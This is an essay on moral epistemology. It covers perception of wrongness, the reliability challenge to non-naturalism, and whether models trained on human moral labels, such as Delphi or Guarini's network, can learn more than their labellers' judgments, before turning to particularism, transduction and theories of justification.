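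Werner (2023), in *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism*, points out that many philosophers think we perceive other things that may cause nothing, such as silence, or the fact that we could pick up a cup, so wrongness is less of a special case. He suggests a weaker causal requirement, that either the property itself or the simpler properties through which we perceive it must help to cause the experience. The case of the burning cat meets this requirement. Someone who denies that we literally hear silence could keep the stricter requirement.

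Nourbakhshi replaces supervenience with grounding, the relation in which some facts hold because others do. He argues that grounding is enough like causation to rule out accidents. He adds that it may even rule them out better, since grounds necessitate what they ground, while causes produce their effects only given the actual laws of nature.

Both replies explain how the burning is linked to its wrongness, but nothing so far explains why the witness's verdict, which is also linked to the burning, should match that wrongness. A man who grew up thinking that burning cats is harmless fun could see the same flames, and the act would be wrong because of the same facts. His connection to the wrongness would be as good as the witness's, but his upbringing would reliably cause him to judge the act fine.

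This is essentially Crow's objection. He is willing to grant that an indirect link satisfies the causal requirement on perception, but he denies that it explains why moral perception would be reliable. When you touch a tomato, he says, your mind works like a photocopier and reproduces what reaches it. Wrongness never reaches the witness's senses, so her mind has to add it by following what Crow calls bridge-principles, which connect non-moral features to moral ones. She needn't believe these principles or be able to state them. But if her perceptual system followed the principle that torturing babies is right, every such act would look right to her. Moral perception is reliable only if the principles we follow are mostly true, and Crow thinks its defenders assume this without explaining it.

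One reply is that ordinary perception relies on bridge-principles too. We see a tomato as a whole fruit though only the front reflects light to our eyes. Crow leaves it to others to say how this differs from perceiving wrongness. One fairly obvious difference is that you can walk round a tomato, and if half of them turned out to have no back, you would stop seeing them as whole. It is much less clear what could check and correct perceptions of wrongness in this way.

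Crow thinks non-naturalist moral perception is as mysterious as rationalism, the view that we know substantive truths by thought alone. He takes no position on whether rationalists can answer that objection. So his argument gives no reason to think the witness is wrong about the cat, but it does remove the main advantage that moral perception seemed to have over intuition.

### Why would anyone's moral beliefs be reliable?

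David Enoch, himself a non-naturalist, turned this into a general demand in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He argues that the best version of the challenge is to explain the correlation between our normative beliefs and independent normative truths. Lutz's *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* quotes Enoch's 2011 book, where he says that the normative judgments we accept are very often true, although our judging doesn't make them true and their truth doesn't cause us to judge. That leaves an "unexplained striking correlation".

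Hartry Field had raised the same worry about mathematics. If someone's beliefs about a remote village in Nepal were nearly all true, although no news from the village had ever reached her, we would want an explanation.

Enoch answers that a third factor could explain both sides of the correlation. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that Enoch's third factor involves the goodness of survival. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution favoured ancestors whose values helped them survive. Then those ancestors would have tended to value things that really were good, even though goodness never caused them to.

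Enoch's explanation assumes that survival is good, which is itself a moral belief, so it relies on the kind of belief whose reliability it is supposed to explain. Lutz reports that some defenders see nothing wrong with this, and nobody can show that vision is reliable without relying on the senses somewhere. But members of a clan that cares nothing for outsiders could give an explanation of the same form. They could say that loyalty to the clan is good, that their upbringing gave them beliefs that promote loyalty, and that their moral beliefs are therefore reliable. To reject this explanation, we have to reject its moral premise. A third-factor explanation like Enoch's might be correct, but it won't help anyone who doesn't already know which side has the right values.

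Lutz thinks reliability is the wrong thing to ask about. In his example, a stage hypnotist makes Connie believe, whenever a bell rings, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked the claim at random and thinks it is false. Since methane couldn't have been anything else, Connie's method can never give her a false belief, yet she is right by luck. Werner's dissertation makes a similar point about any necessary truth. If it were enough that a belief couldn't have been false, theists could defend belief in God merely by saying that God exists necessarily if at all.

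Lutz concludes that a person has non-inferential knowledge of a fact only if that fact helps to explain the experiences or intuitions on which she bases her belief. He thinks it isn't enough for the fact and the experiences to share a cause, because everything shares a cause if we go back to the Big Bang. If he is right, and non-natural facts explain none of our experiences, then non-inferential knowledge of non-natural moral facts is impossible. That would refute intuitionists who appeal to seemings as well as those who appeal to perception. Non-naturalists usually reject the requirement.

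Werner tries to explain how moral perception could be reliable if non-naturalism is true. He admits that good eyesight isn't enough, since ghost hunters can't learn about ghosts from a meter that reliably detects electromagnetic fields. But he says that on many theories of how mental states represent things, a perception represents badness only because of some explanatory connection to badness. If so, badness helps to explain why we have such perceptions. He concedes that this depends on unsettled questions about representation. Non-naturalists can say how a moral verdict might count as perception, but they haven't explained its reliability in a way that a doubter would have to accept.

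### A parallel argument about models

Someone could argue about trained models in much the same way:

1. Labels drive training.
2. People's judgments cause the labels.
3. So the model learns what people judge, and the actual wrongness of the acts adds nothing.

Delphi fits this description best. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it directly on people's ethical judgments, for instance that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news isn't. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they found that it generalised well to new situations but also showed biases and inconsistencies. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, argues that Delphi can only approximate the moral judgments of the population that supplied its training data.

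This is clearly right in part. Suppose two collections of exam stories have the same wording and the same labels. In the first, the students really were cheating, and in the second, the examiners had allowed the notes, but the stories don't mention it. If we train a model on each collection, with the same starting weights and the same random choices, the two models will have identical weights even though the moral facts differ.

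A model trained on labels can, however, do more than copy them. Research on weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model, the student, on the answers of a weaker one, the teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a model at the level of GPT-4 that learned from one at the level of GPT-2 recovered a substantial part of the gap in performance between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. The paper looks for an explanation in complementary knowledge, meaning that the student already has knowledge the teacher lacks. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) show in simplified mathematical models that a student can take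 the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for features the teacher can't capture.

So a moral model could in principle become better at moral judgment than its labellers. It may have been trained on many accounts of what wage theft does to a family, something a hurried labeller never considered. But it could also learn the labellers' prejudices. Some explanations of weak-to-strong generalization assume that training stops before the student model has fully learned the errors of its teacher, here the labellers, and a consistent prejudice is particularly easy to learn. The model's earlier training also used human writing, which may well contain the same prejudice.

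The claim that people's judgments cause the labels is mostly true. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that some of Delphi's training examples weren't moral judgments, and *Position* (2026) notes that people's judgments vary over time, so the same case might get a different label next year. But those judgments have causes too. A labeller wrote "wrong" because she read about the hidden notes, so the model may also learn to respond to the notes.

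Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion is misleading. Suppose a model learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays that radiologists have labelled. Once the images and labels are fixed, the disease makes no further difference to the model's weights. But pneumonia caused the shadows on the images and, through them, the labels, so we wouldn't conclude that the model has learned only what radiologists think. The moral case is different only if wrongness doesn't cause the labels as pneumonia does. Non-naturalists who think wrongness causes nothing must accept that difference, and they then have to explain why the labels are mostly right, which is Enoch's demand again, applied to the labellers.

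### Children learn from labels too

Faraci mentions a woman called Carla who learned the word "wrong" as a child from adults who pointed at things and told her, "That is wrong." He says that if she got her concept this way, we still have to explain how those adults knew what was wrong. Carla's position is much like Delphi's, so if learning from other people's verdicts prevents a model from learning about wrongness, it should prevent her too.

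Carla still learns from more than a model like Delphi, which got a short description and a verdict. She feels it when someone cheats her, she sees the faces of people she has hurt, and they can tell her what she did to them. This might lead her to notice that her teachers never considered how a certain group of people felt. Her advantage is that she knows more about the base properties, and it shrinks as models learn from victims' own accounts and from images. If wrongness causes nothing, Carla has no more contact with it than the model does.

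Enoch's explanation also applies more directly to Carla than to the model, because her ancestors had to survive and the model had no ancestors. The model can still inherit reliability from its labellers, with some loss. If labellers choose correctly between "wrong" and "fine" in 95% of cases, and a model matches their labels in 90%, the model is right in between 85% and 95% of cases. The figure depends on how many of the labels it departs from are correct.

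### Ten thousand labelled cases

Suppose people have labelled each of 10,000 described acts "wrong" or "fine". They are right about 9,500. The 500 they get wrong are all the cases about migrant farm workers, whom they don't take seriously. For example, when an employer withholds a month's wages from one of these workers, they label it "fine".

A model that reproduces every label scores 100% on agreement, but it is correct in only 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, or 95%, and in none of the cases about farm workers. A second model that gave the right verdict in every case would score only 95% on agreement, so choosing between them by that score would mean choosing the worse one. Training also pushes a model toward the labels, even when they are wrong. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 and the label is "fine", its error is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it had given "fine" a probability of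 0.99, its error would have been about 0.01.

No test that relies on these labels can reveal the problem, because its score depends only on the model's answers and the labels. If the labellers had been right and had given the same labels, the model would have given the same answers and received the same scores, including 100% on the farm-worker cases. Holding back 1,000 cases for a final test doesn't help. About 50 of them will concern farm workers, and a model that has learned the labellers' pattern will match those labels too.

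More labellers would help only if their errors were independent. If three people each independently had a 5% chance of error on every case, their majority verdict would be wrong about 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If everyone shares the same prejudice, a thousand labellers will still get all 500 cases wrong.

This problem also arises in research on algorithmic fairness, where *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calls it target variable bias. For example, arrest records may be wrong about who has committed crimes, and wrong more often for one group than for another. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes a partial remedy, which is to assume a limit on the errors and calculate the worst case. If at most a share *e* of all labels is wrong, and a group makes up a share *g* of the cases, then a model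 that matches every label is correct on that group at least 1 − *e*/*g* of the time, as long as *e* is no larger than *g*. If we assume a limit of 5%, which the labels can't confirm, this guarantees at least 75% accuracy on a group of 2,000 cases but nothing on our group of 500.

We could learn more by changing only who loses the wages and seeing whether the verdict changes. This test needs no labels, and it would show that the model treats farm workers differently. But to call that a mistake, we would need to judge that being a farm worker makes no moral difference here, and the labels imply that it does. In criticizing moral benchmarks, *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) distinguishes more generally between how ethical a machine is and how closely it agrees with some set of humans on average.

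### If wrongness isn't non-natural

The example assumes that each case has a right answer. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that every moral benchmark assumes this, and that non-cognitivists deny it because they think moral claims can't be true or false. A non-cognitivist can still condemn the labellers' treatment of farm workers, but she wouldn't call it a measurement error.

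Suppose instead that wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering. Suffering makes people cry out, and their cries cause others to condemn what is happening. The causal objection then no longer applies to wrongness, Enoch's correlation can have an ordinary explanation, and wrongness may well help to cause the labels. Recognising wrongness could still take background knowledge. Faraci imagines a man who steps in a puddle and exclaims that he has H2O on his shoes. Unless he can see molecules, he can perceive the water as H2O only because he already knows that water is H2O. In the same way, someone might see suffering without seeing that it makes the act wrong. Whatever wrongness is, labellers who ignore the suffering of farm workers will still mislabel the cases that involve it among the 10,000.

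The answer changes more if wrongness depends on how people respond, as many think colour does. On this view, a chair's other properties, not its brownness, cause us to see brown, yet we can still see that the chair is brown. McBrayer thinks moral properties could work the same way. Werner describes an even closer connection for beauty. If a painting is beautiful exactly when normal adults believe it is, their belief is part of what makes it beautiful.

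If these labellers' responses settled what was wrong, they couldn't have been mistaken about the farm workers, and the model that copied them would be 100% correct. That is hard to accept, because their indifference would then have made it fine to keep the wages. It is more plausible that wrongness depends on the responses of well-informed, impartial people, or of everyone affected, including the workers. On that view, the labellers could be wrong about all 500 cases, and we might find this out by asking the workers.

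## Learning to judge cases without learning a rule

Carla learned "wrong" from adults who pointed at things, and Delphi learned it from labelled descriptions. Nobody gave either a definition. Several philosophers think that good human judges also learn from cases and have no true general principles to apply. People who distrust a model's verdicts often complain that it only matches patterns, as if someone who sees or intuits that an act is wrong must be doing something quite different. If the philosophers are right, this complaint is weak until we know what the patterns consist of.

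### Dancy's case against principles

Particularism is the view that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on true general principles. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, describes it as a family of views that challenge how Kant, Mill and nearly every other major moral philosopher worked. Ross had already given up on a single master principle, but he kept a list of prima facie duties. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, notes that particularists reject any such list, whether it contains seven principles or 207.

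Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks moral questions have right answers, and he is neither a sceptic nor a relativist. But on his view, as Marrone (2021) explains in *A particularistic moral mind*, acting morally isn't a matter of applying principles to cases. His main argument is that reasons are holistic, meaning that the same feature can count in favour of one act, against another, and be irrelevant to a third. Ross, by contrast, thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it.

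In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) gives several examples that favour holism. Causing pain usually matters morally, but it hardly seems to when a nurse draws blood for a cholesterol test. Lying doesn't seem to matter in a game called Bluffing, whose rules allow it. The colour of your shoelaces almost never matters, but it does if you promised your girlfriend you would wear the yellow ones.

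Dancy's version of holism is moderate. He allows that a feature such as killing can count against an act by default, though other features may cancel or reverse that effect. He also distinguishes reasons from the conditions that let them operate. For example, if you couldn't have kept a promise, breaking it doesn't count against you, though your inability wasn't a reason to break it.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but still believe in principles, because they think we can write the exceptions into the principle. For example, a principle might say that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act unless the promise was coerced, but that it still counts if the coercion was meant to protect innocent people. Tsu replies that more exceptions keep arising, such as a promise to strangle the neighbour's cat or a promise that the other person has asked you not to keep. He reasonably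 doubts that anyone could manage the resulting collection of rules, but this doesn't show that the list of exceptions never ends.

Particularists must still explain how we know what a feature contributes in a new case. They typically compare this knowledge to perception. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, warns that the comparison can reduce moral knowledge to a set of separate observations. If a feature's significance could change freely from case to case, it would be hard to see how judging a hundred cases prepared anyone for the next one.

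### Whether wrong acts have anything in common

Suppose we listed every wrong act ever committed and described each one in non-moral terms. The list would include pouring gasoline on a cat and lighting it, copying from a sheet of paper during an exam, and keeping back a month's wages. John McDowell holds that there might be no way to group together exactly the acts on this list using only non-moral terms. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral concepts.

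Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience. An exact duplicate of any act on the list would also be wrong, but that doesn't explain what the burning has in common with the unpaid wages. McDowell thinks sharing a "form of life", a phrase he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, lets people see which acts belong together. Similarly, competent speakers can tell whether a remark is an explanation or an appeal without consulting a rule.

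Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning:

1. People learn "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply it competently to indefinitely many new ones.
2. Beings with limited minds could do this only if wrong acts shared some pattern in non-moral terms.
3. So wrong acts share such a pattern, and moral concepts aren't shapeless.

Tsu rejects the second premise, drawing on the philosopher Paul Churchland. On Churchland's account, we learn a concept by acquiring a prototype, which is a cluster of features that typical members have. Other members resemble the prototype more or less closely, and no feature has to belong to every member. Jackson, Pettit and Smith expected this reply, and say that resembling a prototype is itself a pattern, which we can state as a list of alternatives: an act is wrong if it has feature A, or B, or C, and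 so on.

Tsu objects that the list treats each feature as enough by itself to make an act wrong, whereas the features in a prototype belong together. Tsu also objects that the list can't explain why some wrongs are more typical than others, since an act either satisfies it or doesn't. Both objections work against the simple list, but a slightly better one avoids them. Suppose an act is wrong when it has at least three out of five features. We can write that as a list of ten alternatives, one for each way of choosing three features from five, and measure typicality by counting how many features an act has. This pattern is messier, but it can still be stated in non-moral terms.

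The argument from learning therefore seems to succeed if "pattern" means any formula at all. But this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a formula that fits every case people have judged so far might fail on the next one. McDowell could say that only someone who grasps the moral point of the classification would know how to classify new cases.

Language models learn from finite text and give sensible verdicts on many new cases, but that text is full of words like "cruel", "embezzle" and "hoodlum", which already express moral judgments. Their success shows that a model can learn the pattern from descriptions that people wrote with moral interests in mind. This doesn't settle the question in favour of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because the pattern may not be visible in descriptions written without those interests.

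### Transduction

Harman asked whether a person could be justified in a verdict about one case without accepting, even tacitly, a general principle that covers it. He found a model for this in a distinction that Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, drew between two ways of learning from labelled examples. In induction, the learner uses the examples to choose a general rule and then applies the rule to new cases. In transduction, the learner uses the labelled examples together with the particular new cases to label those cases directly.

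Suppose we score exam cases from 0 to 10 by how much outside help the candidate used. People have labelled four cases, those at 0 and 1 as "fine" and those at 9 and 10 as "wrong". Three new cases arrive, at 3, 4 and 6. An inductive learner might adopt the rule that anything above 5, the midpoint between the two labelled groups, is wrong. It would then label the cases at 3 and 4 "fine" and the case at 6 "wrong".

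A transductive learner considers all seven cases at once: 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10. It might assume that cases of the same kind lie close together, and divide them at the widest gap between the labelled groups. That gap runs from 6 to 9, so it labels the new cases, 3, 4 and 6, "fine". If 6 had been the only new case, the widest gap would have run from 1 to 6, and the same method would have labelled it "wrong".

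This is a strange way to judge a student, because whether he cheated can't depend on which other students are judged in the same week. A defender can fairly reply that the other cases are only evidence about where the boundary lies, and that evidence can change while the facts stay the same. But the evidence is only as good as the assumption that boundaries run through gaps between cases. In ethics, two almost identical cases can differ in the one respect that matters, such as whether the examiner gave permission.

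Harman took transduction seriously because, according to statistical learning theory, it can work better than inferring a general rule first. He concluded that it can be a reasonable way to reach verdicts, including moral ones. He considered it a hard empirical question whether people actually reason this way.

The theory itself studies how well a method that learned from examples will do on new cases. It assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same probability distribution, but it doesn't assume that anyone knows what the distribution is. One of its simplest results concerns induction. Suppose a learner chooses from *N* possible rules, and its choice fits all *m* labelled examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new cases is at most:

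(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 100 possible rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.8%. With only our four exam cases, it is 190%, which guarantees nothing.

When there are infinitely many possible rules, the theory replaces *N* with the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "wrong above a certain score" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single case either label, but with two cases they can't label the lower-scoring one "wrong" and the higher-scoring one "fine". If the VC dimension is finite, enough examples still guarantee a low error rate for a rule that fits them all.

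"Error" here means disagreement with the labels, so a learner could be guaranteed a low error rate and still misjudge every case in which an employer kept a farm worker's wages, if the labels are wrong about those cases.

### Objections from Thagard and Shafer

Harman developed these ideas with the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni in the book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, replied that much of transduction is old. John Stuart Mill thought people could reason directly from case to case. Bertrand Russell argued that if A, B and C have all died, we do better to infer directly that Socrates is mortal than to infer first that all men are mortal, since the general claim is less likely to be true. Thagard thought that only the use of information about which new cases have come up was new, and he knew of no evidence that people learn concepts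 this way.

He also objected that people want understanding as well as reliability. I may be able to tell that a man staggering down the street is drunk because I have seen many drunks. But to explain why he is staggering, I need the generalization that alcohol impairs control of movement. Similarly, a moral judge might correctly condemn acts because they resemble others she has condemned, without knowing what makes them wrong.

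Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, questioned the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as old ones. Gottfried Leibniz made this objection in 1703, when Jacob Bernoulli proposed to calculate the chances of death from past records. Leibniz said that new diseases might appear and that past records set no limit on them. New kinds of wrong also appear, so someone who learned about privacy from cases of opened letters may have no useful precedent for an employer who tracks workers' phones.

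Shafer added that the theory's guarantees require "cosmic sample sizes". For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, ln *N* in the simple formula above is about 11 billion, so the formula guarantees nothing until we have more than 11 billion labelled cases. Learning methods often do much better than their guarantees, and Shafer thought this was largely due to the choice of features. A method can cope with a changing mixture of cases as long as the relation between the features and the label stays fairly stable. For moral cases, this suggests a reason to prefer the grounds as features. Cheaters may switch from hidden notes to earpieces, but using forbidden help that others lack will still be unfair.

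In Shafer's last example, opposing lawyers each offer a juror a different series of past cases to compare with the one in front of her. Statistical learning theory doesn't determine which series she should use. The same difficulty arises in judging an employer who keeps a worker's wages. One person will compare this with ordinary contract disputes, and another with theft.

In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) said they had never meant the theory to cover all inductive reasoning. They thought its assumptions hold well enough for some tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and agreed that choosing features is "much more an art than a science". They said that applying the theory to jurors would require examples of verdicts already known to be correct, perhaps from experienced judges. Getting such examples is also the main obstacle in ethics,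 because people disagree about whose verdicts to use.

They also rejected Thagard's suggestion that neural networks reason from cases without rules. Once its weights are fixed, a trained network computes a function that classifies every possible input, and in their view that function is a rule. The same is true of a program that gives each new case the label of the most similar old one. By this standard, a language model that judges a single case isn't performing transduction, because training had already fixed the function it uses.

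Particularists can accept Harman and Kulkarni's point fairly easily. Nobody could state, remember or argue from a function with billions of weights, so it is very unlike the principles particularists reject. But the point does show that it is wrong to describe a trained model as having no rule.

### A network trained on killing and letting die

In 1999 Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this with a network he called the Moral Case Classifier. It is tiny by present standards, with 57 units that each hold a number. Eight units receive a phrase, 24 hidden units process it, 24 context units keep a copy of the hidden units' values, and one output unit gives the verdict as 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

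In every case either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini could add any of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives each case one phrase at a time, and its context units serve as its memory of earlier phrases. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) gives sample cases in which killing to make money and letting someone die out of revenge are impermissible, but killing in self-defense to protect innocent people is permissible if it saves many of them.

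Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much better when he gave it a target verdict after each part of a case than when he gave it one only at the end. Some versions of the network couldn't learn at all with only the final verdict.

The most interesting cases come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on abortion. Thomson imagines that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people accept the verdict about the violinist but not the one about abortion, because they think that disconnecting yourself lets someone die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini labelled the network's training cases to match this position. Four were cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, all labelled permissible,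 and four were cases of killing for the same purpose, all labelled impermissible. The network then classified all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind, in line with this position.

Guarini then investigated how the network had done this. The training data included no bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill", which give no motive or consequence. When he tested the network on such cases, it classified them as impermissible. When he replaced the killing with a meaningless input and left only the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". This suggests that the two features have opposite effects on the verdict, and that killing outweighs freedom from a burden when they occur together.

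Guarini found further evidence in the hidden units, whose 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. He compared cases using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group, adjusted for how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its hidden-unit values were closer to those of the permissible cases. His explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, and that the weights between them and the output reverse the balance. He thinks something similar may happen in a person who condemns abortion after rape but is struck by how much it resembles the case of the violinist.

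In these results, adding a killing tended to move a case one way and adding freedom from a burden moved it the other. This would be hard to explain if killing-for-freedom counted against an act only as an indivisible whole. Guarini concludes that the network relies on contributory standards. Such a standard specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much it counts or whether something else outweighs it. For example, one standard might be that killing counts against an act. Contributory standards are therefore close to Ross's prima facie duties. The network can't state its standards, which are implicit in its weights.

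Guarini also makes a general argument against extreme holism, the view that features have no default tendencies. If a learner could apply nothing it knew about killing in one case to killing in another, it would need a separate entry for every case, as in a lookup table, and would have no basis for judging a new one. This argument doesn't apply to Dancy's moderate holism, which allows defaults. Against that version, Guarini describes a group of people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in the entrance. To get out, they might have to kill him, wound him badly, or merely ask him to make an effort. Killing him seems morally much more like wounding him than like asking him, even if all three are permissible. This makes sense if killing still counts against the act when saving everyone outweighs it.

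The cave example is persuasive about killing, but the experiment is weaker evidence about morality in general. Guarini supplied both the labels and the morally relevant features. A network with hidden units can also learn from labels on which a feature's significance reverses when it is combined with certain others, so the way features behaved in this network mostly reflects its labels. Guarini says that larger systems might work differently. He suggests that features may have strong general tendencies whose exceptions nobody could list in a usable form. Both sides would then be partly right, since good judgment would depend on generalities that no one could state as principles.

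### Moral knowledge as a trained skill

In *Rules*, Churchland doubts that rules are the basis of anyone's moral knowledge. Chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule, but an adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and may even give the food back. Churchland's Aunt Betty lost her ability to use or understand language after a stroke, but she still comforted crying children and shared out the pastries fairly at lunch.

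He compares moral judgment to other skills. An experienced basketball player can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring, but this won't help the novice see which teammate that is. The novice also couldn't search through 10,000 memorized rules during the game. Chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s applied explicit rules to enormous numbers of possible moves. With about 30 moves available each time, looking ahead two moves by each player gives 30⁴, or about 810,000, sequences. Human brains are far too slow for this, so experts must be doing something else.

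Churchland thinks people make moral judgments by recognizing situations. A brain represents what is in front of it as a pattern of activity across a vast number of neurons, and practice gradually changes how it responds to such patterns. On this account, moral perception is a kind of pattern recognition.

His examples show that people can judge well without consulting rules stated in words. But people may still be following rules they can't state, as Wodak's example of grammar suggested. Aunt Betty had also used language for decades before her stroke, so she may have needed rules to learn the skill she later used without them.

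Andy Clark shares much of Churchland's picture of the brain but thinks it undervalues the role of rules. In one of his examples, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school activities that bring her physically close to boys, and the head teacher wants the girl to decide. Clark says they can begin to work out a solution only if each side states the principles behind its view. Tsu thinks stories and particular facts could serve the same purpose. Either way, the parents and the teacher have to put something into words, and skill at judging cases doesn't by itself enable them to do that.

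### Patterns made of grounds

If Churchland is even roughly right, what a judge's patterns consist of matters more than whether the judge matches patterns. A reason-tracking judge of exams responds to a pattern of grounds, even if the pattern has no sharp boundary and she can't describe it. A cue-tracking judge relies on furtive glances and sleeves. He would gain nothing by turning his cues into a principle such as "anyone who takes something out of his sleeve is cheating", because the principle would still consist of cues.

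High accuracy doesn't show which kind of pattern a judge has learned. Steging and colleagues (2021) describe neural networks trained to decide who qualified for an invented welfare benefit for elderly people, which had six independent conditions. The networks were more than 98% accurate, but specially designed test cases revealed that they hadn't properly learned two of the conditions. This can happen when most people who fail one condition also fail another, because a network can then reject them using only the conditions it did learn. A moral judge might similarly overlook consent for years if acts done without it nearly always caused injury as well. Testing the judge on acts done without consent that injure no one can reveal the mistake.

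Because of how it learns, a judge may also respond to something that no one would count as a ground for a verdict. For example, the order in which people hear about moral cases can affect their verdicts, though it usually shouldn't. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared two networks that classified moral situations, only one of which was subject to order effects. That network had advantages in learning and handled noisy input better. So some sensitivity to irrelevant things may be a side effect of an otherwise useful mechanism, and finding it in a judge doesn't show that everything else the judge has learned is a cue.

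Responding to grounds also requires a way to represent them. Guarini points out that rape and enslavement needn't share any explicitly stated feature, though both violate a person's autonomy. Someone without the concept of autonomy might know that both are wrong but see no other similarity. Once she learns the concept, she may suddenly see many cases as alike and notice wrongs she had missed. Guarini's small network couldn't do this without further training, because it could compare cases only through features it had already learned.

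We also cannot always tell by inspecting a pattern whether its features are grounds for the verdict. We may first have to make a moral judgment about whether a feature matters, as with the farm workers' wages.

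## Whether a verdict without reasons can be knowledge

Churchland's Aunt Betty shared out the pastries fairly after a stroke had taken away her language. Did she know the shares were fair, even though she couldn't have said what made them fair? Being right isn't enough for knowledge. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives the example of someone who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even. If he happens to be right, he still doesn't know it. Philosophers traditionally call what he lacks justification, and they disagree about whether a person can have it without being able to cite any grounds.

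### Three accounts of justification

Reliabilists think she can. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Sight and memory are usually reliable, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague. It can be lower than 100%, so a justified belief may be false, but it must be well above half. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. If Aunt Betty's way of judging fairness is usually right, her judgment is justified even if she can't defend it.

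Others think the believer must have some reason, from her own point of view, to hold the belief. Laurence BonJour is the best-known critic to raise this objection to reliabilism. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes his definition of internalism, the view that everything needed to justify a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. A milder version requires only that she have some reason to trust whatever produced her verdict, so she needn't be able to give grounds for each one.

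Huemer's phenomenal conservatism requires less, since it holds that if something seems true to someone, he has some justification for believing it unless he has a defeater, or ground for doubt. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) discusses a puzzle that illustrates this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. It seems to most people that the ball costs ten cents, so on Huemer's principle they have some justification for believing it. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. This calculation is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the belief is false (the ball costs five cents). Someone might instead learn that about half the students at top universities get the puzzle wrong, and up to 90% elsewhere. That is an undercutting defeater, because it gives him a reason to distrust his first answer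 without showing that the answer is false.

Huemer's main argument, in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), is that nobody can consistently reject the principle. He points out that people reject it because it seems false to them, or because it seems to conflict with other things that seem true. If seemings justify nothing, their rejection isn't justified either. BonJour replied that perhaps only some kinds of seeming justify beliefs. That seems right, but it leaves open whether moral seemings are among them.

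The access view faces a regress. If I need a reason to trust my seemings, I presumably need a reason to trust that reason too, and so on. The view may also imply that small children lack justified beliefs, even though they can see a dog without having any opinion about whether their eyesight is reliable.

### The clairvoyant and the man with a thermometer in his head

BonJour tested reliabilism with an imagined man called Norman, who is clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against it. Norman gets a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. His hunches are always right, so on the simple reliabilist theory the belief is justified. BonJour thinks that conclusion is plainly mistaken. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to drop his belief that the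 president is in New York.

Keith Lehrer's imagined Truetemp has a similar problem. His doctor secretly implants a device during what Truetemp takes to be routine brain surgery. The device measures the air temperature and produces matching thoughts. Later he finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He is right, and would be right about any other temperature, but he has no idea why he thinks so.

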